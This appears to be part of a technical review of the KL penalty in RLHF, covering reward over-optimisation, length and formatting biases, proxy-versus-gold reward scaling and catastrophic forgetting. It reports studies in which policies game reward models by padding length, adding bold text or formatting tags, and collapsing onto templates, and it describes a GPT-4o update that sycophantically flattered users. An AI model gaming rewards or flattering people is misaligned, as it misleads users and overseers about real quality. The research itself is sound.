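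In the same experiment, training with the length formula and no KL penalty gave win rates of 53%, 58% and 51%, so the improvement disappeared on dialogue and shrank on general questions. The average dialogue response reached 163 tokens, well past the target of 120. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the reference policy would rarely write, so the policy has to add length by being more descriptive. This plausibly explains how a penalty can improve the text even when the reward is obviously inadequate.

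A larger coefficient did not reliably reduce verbosity. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.12 shortened answers to general questions by almost half, but made little difference to technical answers and left dialogue slightly longer. Length still accounted for much of the remaining gain in reward. On all three datasets, the simulated annotators preferred the policies trained at 0.04, and coefficients above 0.12 interfered with learning.

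Changing the preference data worked better for the technical questions. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before PPO, and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. But balancing the data on general questions reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely better than chance, and on dialogue the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.62.

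Some rewards do not favour length. The scores from one reward model trained for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, and PPO did not make the responses longer. This is expected, since a short refusal is often harmless. The responses did eventually start to look strange in other ways.

### Bold text and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found similar biases in formatting. In about 50,000 comparisons by human users, 39% of the preferred responses contained a list, compared with 32% of the rejected ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones. The gap for bold text was much wider in a dataset judged by GPT-4, where 43% of preferred responses and 17% of rejected ones used it.

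These differences could mean that better models use more formatting. To rule this out, the researchers took responses with one kind of formatting, removed it, and compared the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each kind, and an unbiased judge would favour the formatted version half the time. One open reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, favoured bold text in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%, but emojis in only 15%. GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text in 89.5% of pairs, lists in 76% and emojis in 87%.

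Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues first removed every comparison that contained the formatting in question and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs and lists in 51%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Adding bold-text pairs equal to 0.7% of the training data raised the preference for bold text to 88%, and adding the same amount of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%.

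The researchers next trained policies with these reward models, using PPO with an initial coefficient of 0.01 and DPO with a coefficient of 0.1. DPO learns directly from pairs of responses. Both methods increased the use of bold text and lists, and with DPO this happened even when the reward model was trained on the cleaned data. The increase was larger when the policy generated fresh responses throughout training than when it learned from a single fixed batch, because fresh responses let it keep exploiting the bias. The researchers did not vary the coefficient, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger penalty would have helped.

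They had more success correcting the reward model. They gave it a second output, which absorbed the effect of formatting during training, and scored responses with the first output alone. This reduced its preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test.

### Telling the causes apart

These faults have three main causes. People may already favour a feature in the preference data, the reward model may make errors on text unlike its training data, or the policy may collapse onto one response that scores well on many prompts. Several of these can act at once. The last column of the table is an interpretation of each case.

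| Experiment | Output | KL setting | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | The same gibberish after every passage | No penalty | Errors on unfamiliar text, and collapse |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Varied gibberish | No penalty, entropy bonus | Mainly errors on unfamiliar text |
| Stiennon and colleagues | The same complaint about every post | About 250 nats of drift | Errors on unfamiliar text, and collapse |
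| Mukobi and colleagues | A refusal to harmless questions | Coefficient of 0 | Collapse |
| Singhal and colleagues | Longer answers | Coefficients of 0.04 and 0.12 | Bias in the data, amplified by the reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues | More bold text and lists | 0.1 with DPO, initially 0.01 with PPO | Bias in the data |

The KL penalty affects these causes very differently. Suppose the reference policy uses a list in a third of its responses. A policy that always used one, and changed nothing else, would have a KL divergence of only $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats. The over-optimised Reddit policy's KL divergence was more than 200 times as large.

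Suppose the reward model gives any response with a list an extra half point. By the formula in the previous section, the odds of a list increase by a factor of $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.05$ the factor is about 22,000, so the best policy would use a list almost every time. At $\beta=0.5$ the share of responses with lists would still rise from a third to 58%, even though the penalty for a drift of 250 nats would be 125 points. A penalty large enough to rule out the Reddit template completely can therefore leave a strong bias towards lists.

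Long answers and heavy formatting do not by themselves show that $\beta$ is too small. The reference policy already writes long answers and lists fairly often, so making them more common adds little to the KL penalty. Gibberish that scores well is better evidence, since a penalty of ordinary size should outweigh its reward.

A bias in the data can also do serious harm without making the text look odd. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because the model agreed with almost anything. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model replied "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert writes that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version, although some expert testers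 felt that something was off. Lambert does not mention the KL penalty, and the failure does not require an unusually small one, because chat models often agree with the user anyway.

Each cause needs a different check. One can find a bias in the data by comparing preferred with rejected responses, or by editing a single feature of a response and scoring both versions. An error on unfamiliar text is likely where a response has both a high score and a very large log ratio, and people can judge whether it deserves the score. Detecting collapse requires comparing responses to unrelated prompts, because a polite refusal may look normal on its own.

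Raising the coefficient and training again is a less conclusive test. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe repetitive and overly verbose text as typical results of reward hacking. When they raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO training of Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, the proxy reward fell but the policy won more comparisons against its starting model, as one would expect if 0.01 had been too small. But when Singhal and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, both reward and win rate fell, even though their policies at 0.04 were plainly exploiting length.

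## How does quality change as the penalty is loosened?

As the KL penalty weakens, quality usually rises to a peak and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Two OpenAI experiments established this pattern, the first using human judges and the second using a large reward model instead. Newer models mostly show the same pattern, although some experiments end before quality peaks. In others, a weak penalty makes training unstable, and even the reward model's score falls.

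### Human ratings

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies at a range of KL coefficients and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The reward model's scores also predict how often labellers would prefer a policy's summary.

With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, their preference fell short of the prediction and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's judgement, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. This experiment produced the policy that wrote nearly the same complaint about every post, at about 250 nats from the reference policy.

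The earlier covariance formula predicts this shape, with the peak at the point where higher-scoring summaries stop being better on average.

Small changes in the coefficient $\beta$ had a large effect on how far the policy moved from the reference policy. With the reward model used for this curve, the KL divergence was 3.8 nats at a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. Halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five, which is close to the theoretical factor of four for normally distributed scores. If the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best policy has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, which quadruples when $\beta$ halves.

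A policy can safely drift further if the reward model was trained on text like the policy's. Stiennon and colleagues measured the curve with an early reward model. They trained its successor on additional data, including more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the policies trained with KL coefficients of 0.07 and 0.05. A policy trained against the new reward model with a coefficient of 0.05 drifted 18 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

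### A gold reward model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring many such curves precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality.

The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

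In all but one experiment, the KL coefficient was zero. Most of their curves therefore show a policy drifting from its starting point as training continues, and not a set of policies trained at different coefficients. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. This formula fitted the gold scores well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

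$R$ is the gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores zero. The constants $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted to the data. $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$, which was zero in these runs.

The square root makes sense because, when scores are normally distributed, the best policy's proxy reward rises in proportion to $d$, by $\sqrt{2}\,s\,d$. The proxy scores in the experiments also eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$. The logarithm in the formula describes how the gold score falls behind the proxy score.

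### Where the peak lies

To find the peak, set the slope of $R$ to zero:

$$\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\text{RL}}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}.$$

With the invented values $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=0.6$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when $d=e^2\approx7.4$, which is a KL divergence of 55 nats. It falls back to zero at $d=e^3$ (403 nats) and is negative beyond that.

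The constants set the height and position of the peak, but the shape of the curve is the same. When $d$ is $c$ times its value at the peak, the policy achieves a fraction $c(1-\ln c)$ of the maximum gain.

| $d$ relative to the peak | KL in the example (nats) | Gold score in the example | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 1.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 55 | 1.48 | 100% |
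| 2 | 218 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 874 | −2.28 | −155% |

Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, stopping somewhat early does less harm than stopping somewhat late. A run half the ideal length misses 15% of the possible gain, while one twice the ideal length misses 39%. After four times the ideal length, the policy is much worse than it was before training.

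Gao and colleagues chose the formula to summarise their data, after trying several alternatives that fitted or extrapolated less well. They did not derive it from theory. The formula cannot be right for very small drift, because its slope at zero is infinite.

A similar formula, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ with its own fitted constants, describes best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. This formula passed a harder test, because the researchers chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

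Even at $n=60{,}000$, best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning policies had to drift much further for quality to rise and then fall. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that PPO policies had drifted further than best-of-$n$ policies with the same average reward, although people rated the two about equally. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for another.

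### What moves the peak

Larger proxies raised the peak. The fitted $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell steadily as the proxies grew. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. In the example above, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from 55 to 403 nats and double the largest gain.

More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much KL divergence to allow for a given number of comparisons.

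A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Surprisingly, both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run. If a run has $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an additional gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$. With four stages and a total $d$ of 7.4, this would add about 2.1 to the example's 1.48. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

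They attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar text. Random noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold score fall if the noise is normally distributed and independent of true quality. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, like the exploit in the three-response example.

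The main weakness of this method is that it compares the proxy only with the gold model, which is also a language model trained on human comparisons. It doesn't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want. The policies, proxies and gold model were also all based on GPT-3, so they may share some errors. The human ratings of Reddit summaries make it more credible that quality really rises and then falls, but the exact numbers may not hold for human judges.

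### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in one experiment, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a larger coefficient, the KL divergence levelled off earlier, and so did the gold score. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. Gao and colleagues compare the effect of a larger coefficient to early stopping, which means ending a run before quality declines.

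The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. Theory predicts this, because the best policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. But the gold score at a given divergence did not rise, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores.

If this result held generally, no coefficient could produce a better policy than an unpenalised run stopped at the right moment. The penalty would still be convenient, because a run that levels off near the peak doesn't have to end at exactly the right step. But a single unpenalised run passes through the whole curve, so with a trustworthy measure of quality, one could find the peak by testing saved copies of the policy, without a separate run for each coefficient.

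Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, for which they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also note that PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the reference policy. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

A newer experiment casts doubt on the comparison with early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions. They stopped the runs early based on win rate during training and searched for the best KL coefficient at each model size. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference data and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

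| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | Best KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, the last two columns would be about equal, but the penalty added between 4 and 9 points. The search may account for some of this gain, since it gave the penalised runs several attempts. The algorithm may also have contributed. It was a version of GRPO that makes only one update per batch, so PPO's clipping never took effect and the penalty had to do more to limit how far the policy moved. However, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping rarely matters in RLHF, which is evidence against this explanation.

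In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one gave a higher gold score than any coefficient they tried. The policy beat the human-written summaries 62% of the time with a tuned coefficient and 78% of the time with these resets. The best achievable quality therefore depends on the training method as well as the reward model.

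### When the measured reward falls too

A very small coefficient can also lower the reward that training is supposed to raise. Mukobi and colleagues found this when they tried ten coefficients for the PPO runs they compared with SuperHF, their replacement for PPO.

| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

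The reward was lowest with no penalty, highest with a coefficient of 0.2, and somewhat lower at 0.4. LLaMA-7B without further training averaged −2.73 on a set of test prompts, so training with coefficients of 0.1 and below seems not to have improved the model.

Mukobi and colleagues blame unstable training. In their searches for good settings, 37% of PPO runs diverged (the loss exploded), and only 15% increased the reward.

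The earlier variance formula rules out such a drop for the best policy, so the optimiser had not found that policy in these runs. This failure differs from overoptimisation, in which the optimiser succeeds in raising the proxy reward but the proxy is wrong.

The low scores in the table are more likely due to instability than to policies exploiting the reward model used in training. The scores come from a second reward model, trained on different prompts, so a policy that exploited the first model could still have scored poorly. But Mukobi and colleagues found that the two models usually scored the same text similarly.

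The two failures need different remedies. If the proxy reward is high but the text is bad, a better reward model, a stronger penalty or a shorter run may help. If the proxy reward has collapsed, settings such as the learning rate and batch size are the first things to check. The two failures are easy to confuse because a larger coefficient can help with both.

The best coefficient in this table is not a general recommendation. Each figure is an average over 400 responses, so differences of about 0.1 could be due to chance. The other settings came from the best PPO run, which used a coefficient of 0.2, so the comparison favoured 0.2.

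SuperHF itself behaved more as the theory predicts. With no penalty, it reached its highest reward, but its responses became very similar. At a coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the responses stayed almost as varied as LLaMA's. GPT-4 rated SuperHF policies well across a wide range of coefficients and badly only at the extremes.

### Newer models

Several recent studies find that quality still falls when the penalty is too weak. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a new training method with standard ones on models including Llama 3 8B. On questions testing helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the new method's policy to one trained by PPO without a penalty in 76% of comparisons, to the supervised fine-tuned model in 72%, and to PPO with a KL penalty in 59%. These three baselines ranked in the same order on two other dialogue tests.

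This suggests that PPO without a penalty made the model slightly worse, while PPO with a penalty improved it. The evidence is indirect because these figures all compare the policies with a fourth one, and Mukobi and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences among models can be circular. On Reddit summaries, even PPO without a penalty seemed to improve on the starting model.

Ackermann and colleagues provide a clearer case because they used school-level mathematics problems with known answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on these problems and used another language model as the judge. When they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply, but the share of correct answers peaked early. The policy had learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without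 a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO runs on Pythia models eventually overoptimise when the KL coefficient is reduced. The KL divergence between successive updates stayed small even in those runs, which suggests that PPO's updates did not cause the overoptimisation. The paper also tested an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. With the bonus, the same KL divergence affected models differently. It came with severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

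Testing different coefficients can reveal overoptimisation only if quality is also measured by something other than the proxy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, varied the coefficient for PPO and a rival algorithm and plotted the reward model's score against KL divergence. The two algorithms gave very similar curves. These curves are useful for comparing the algorithms, but they cannot show where quality peaks, because the reward model's score is itself the proxy.

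The main apparent exception comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, in which a judge model repeatedly picks the better of two new responses. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. They tried five coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest gave the best stories. The highest gold rating rose from 357 at 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002, on an Elo scale like the one used for chess players, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

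These runs may have ended before quality peaked, since they lasted about 260 steps and the paper's main runs lasted about 460. Quality did decline in some of the main runs, at a coefficient of 0.02. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding, the largest policy's gold rating peaked at around step 130 and then fell. Across eight settings, the ratings of policies trained with such judges fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 points for policies whose judges answered directly.

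The gold standard may also have missed a decline in quality. The judges were trained on its labels and came from the same model family, so a policy could exploit errors that the judges shared with the gold standard. In one of the main runs, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated point began with the same line.

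## Does a weak penalty make a model forget?

A weak penalty allows forgetting but does not cause it by itself. In several experiments, reinforcement learning with no KL penalty left a model's other abilities almost intact. InstructGPT lost abilities despite its penalty, and a coefficient 100 times larger did not restore them. Forgetting seems to depend mainly on how far training moves the model, and the coefficient is only one influence on that distance.

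### Forgetting without reward hacking

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on something new makes a model lose earlier abilities. It can happen even when the reward has no errors. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama 3.1 8B to solve Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Every solution in the training data was correct, and the model's accuracy on the puzzle rose by 25.5 percentage points, but its win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero.

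A good enough measure of quality on the training task will reveal reward hacking, but only tests of the model's other abilities will reveal forgetting. Without those tests, a run can look entirely successful while the model loses some of them.

Training averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, so a prompt outside that set affects neither. If the training prompts are all requests for summaries, the policy could lose its ability to translate French without increasing the penalty.

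The KL penalty protects other abilities only indirectly. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so discouraging large changes in its outputs on the training prompts may also limit changes on other prompts.

### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on public language benchmarks as well as on customers' requests. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest model's answers were true 76% of the time after PPO, compared with 28% for GPT-3. Scores on some other benchmarks fell, as the table shows for the 175-billion-parameter models. Each prompt included a few solved examples, and higher scores are better.

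| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about details in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

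The PPO models had a KL penalty towards the supervised fine-tuned model, and four of the five scores still fell well below that model's. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered three of the scores. A penalty towards the fine-tuned model cannot repair such losses, since it pulls the policy towards a model that already has them. (The SFT and PPO columns are not an exact before-and-after comparison, because the PPO runs started from a version with less fine-tuning and some pretraining text mixed in.)

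Some of the losses look much worse without solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1. Part of this drop may be due to a change in style. The score measures word overlap with a short reference answer such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. When the prompt included solved examples, which show the expected format, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. The PPO model still scored about 8 points lower, which is better evidence of a lost ability.

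Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep training on the original kind of text. Alongside the PPO updates, they raised the probability of passages from GPT-3's pretraining data by adding this term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the term. The term acts directly on text that the customers' prompts leave out. It is also equivalent to minimising a KL divergence with the pretraining distribution as the first argument, which heavily penalises a model for assigning very low probability to text that occurs in the data. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the declines on DROP and SQuADv2, the two benchmarks used for tuning. A value of 27.8 worked well for every model size. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much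 as before, but the extra text doubled the training time.

Adding pretraining text partly fixed the problem. The largest model's score on DROP without examples recovered only to 15.2. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even with the pretraining text.

### A coefficient 100 times larger

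Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could prevent forgetting without the pretraining text. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model and tried coefficients up to 2.0, 100 times their default of 0.02. In these runs the reference policy was the original pretrained GPT model, so the penalty pulled towards a model that still had the lost abilities.

Even with a KL coefficient of 2.0, scores on the reading comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, while the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. The drop in reward shows that the penalty was strong enough to constrain the policy on customers' requests. Using the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference gave similar results. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself is critical to recovering the scores.

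The experiment covers one small model and two benchmarks, but later work is consistent with its results. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse KL penalty, with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions. Weak penalties had almost no effect on forgetting, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the earlier abilities.

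The KL penalty was a poor way to preserve other skills, but it still improved responses when training included pretraining text. Labellers rated the resulting policies poorly at coefficients of 0 and 2, and highest at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### Reinforcement learning with no penalty

If a small coefficient were enough to cause forgetting, removing the penalty should cause the most. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward depended only on success. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts.

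They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new skill and keeping earlier ones. They tested the language models' earlier abilities, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and writing code, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the earlier ones nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only when the model lost much of its earlier ability. The difference was largest in mathematics.

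Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the other tasks, as well as on harder mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss means the other abilities improved slightly.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
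|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues repeated them with the coefficient at zero, the balance of gains and losses was similar in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. GRPO with the penalty had also lost the most in that case, so a penalty may start to matter when a task disturbs other abilities more.

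### Why the model's own responses help

Both groups credit on-policy data, meaning responses that the model itself writes during training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two were on-policy, and two trained the model on a fixed set of responses from other models. In each pair, one method used both correct and wrong answers, and the other used only correct ones. Models trained with the on-policy methods forgot little, and those trained with the other two forgot much more, whether or not the method used wrong answers.

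Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the wrong answers and make every correct one $1/0.3$ times as probable. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats. Training on a fixed set of solutions by another model can require a much larger change, because their wording or method may be very improbable under the reference policy.

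Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy training without a penalty ends at the perfect policy closest to its starting point. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of language models. The theorem helps explain their results but does not guarantee them.

Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses can still cause forgetting if the responses were all written before training. These responses are samples from the filtered model, the closest target to the starting model that always answers correctly. Yet when Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B this way on general knowledge questions, it moved 39 nats from the starting model, compared with 4 nats under GRPO, and lost 35 points on other tasks. It probably learned those particular samples because it trained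 on the same few repeatedly. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that on-policy reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the starting policy produced.

### How well drift predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* makes the stronger claim that forgetting follows from the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. The fit is often quoted as an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that a curve based on KL divergence explains 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert gives this figure in *Lecture 10* without saying that it comes from a toy problem. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

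In the toy problem, a small network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained to tell odd digits from even ones. Any answer with the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could achieve perfect accuracy. The researchers then measured how well the network still recognised clothing. When they plotted this against KL divergence, the results from supervised and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve.

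Because the problem was simple, Shenfeld and colleagues could work out which set of perfectly accurate labels required the least drift from the original model. A model trained on those labels with supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is their best evidence that forgetting depends more on drift than on the training algorithm.

That divergence puts the original model first, whereas the RLHF penalty puts the trained policy first. In the toy problem, the divergence in the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed were much weaker predictors, with $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58. The quantity that the RLHF penalty limits is therefore a reasonable warning sign of forgetting, at least in this case.

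Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their two smaller models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (an $R^2$ of about 0.27). GRPO moved Llama 1B by 71 nats on Countdown without any loss elsewhere. Qwen 1.5B moved by only 3 nats when fine-tuned on its own responses for general knowledge, but it lost 14 points.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from combining tasks. Every method drifted many times further on Countdown than on the other tasks, so a given number of nats does not mean the same thing on each task. Within each model and task, GRPO had the smallest drift and the smallest loss. But of the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one that drifted more did not always lose more. On general knowledge, Qwen 1.5B lost 12 points after drifting 9 nats when trained on another model's responses, and 14 points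 after drifting 3 nats when trained on its own.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also argues that KL divergence in a model's outputs does not fully predict forgetting. It compares the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly. Drift is a useful predictor of forgetting when comparing runs on the same task, but the same amount of drift does not mean the same amount of forgetting in every setting.

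### Testing a changed rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is often cited alongside these comparisons, but it measures how well a model follows a rule that differs from the one used in training. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to follow directions through a city. The model gave its moves as compass directions such as "north" during training, but the test used relative directions such as "left". Before further training, it chose the correct move 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

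The differences were smaller in a card game where the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Face cards were worth 10 in training and 11 to 13 in the test. Success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model in the navigation test may have kept its spatial reasoning but lost the ability to follow a changed instruction. It scored 1.3%, much lower than it would have by guessing among the few relative directions, so it was probably still answering with compass directions. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt recovered abilities that had seemed lost. Lambert, however, describes the navigation result as fine-tuning destroying spatial reasoning that the model already had.

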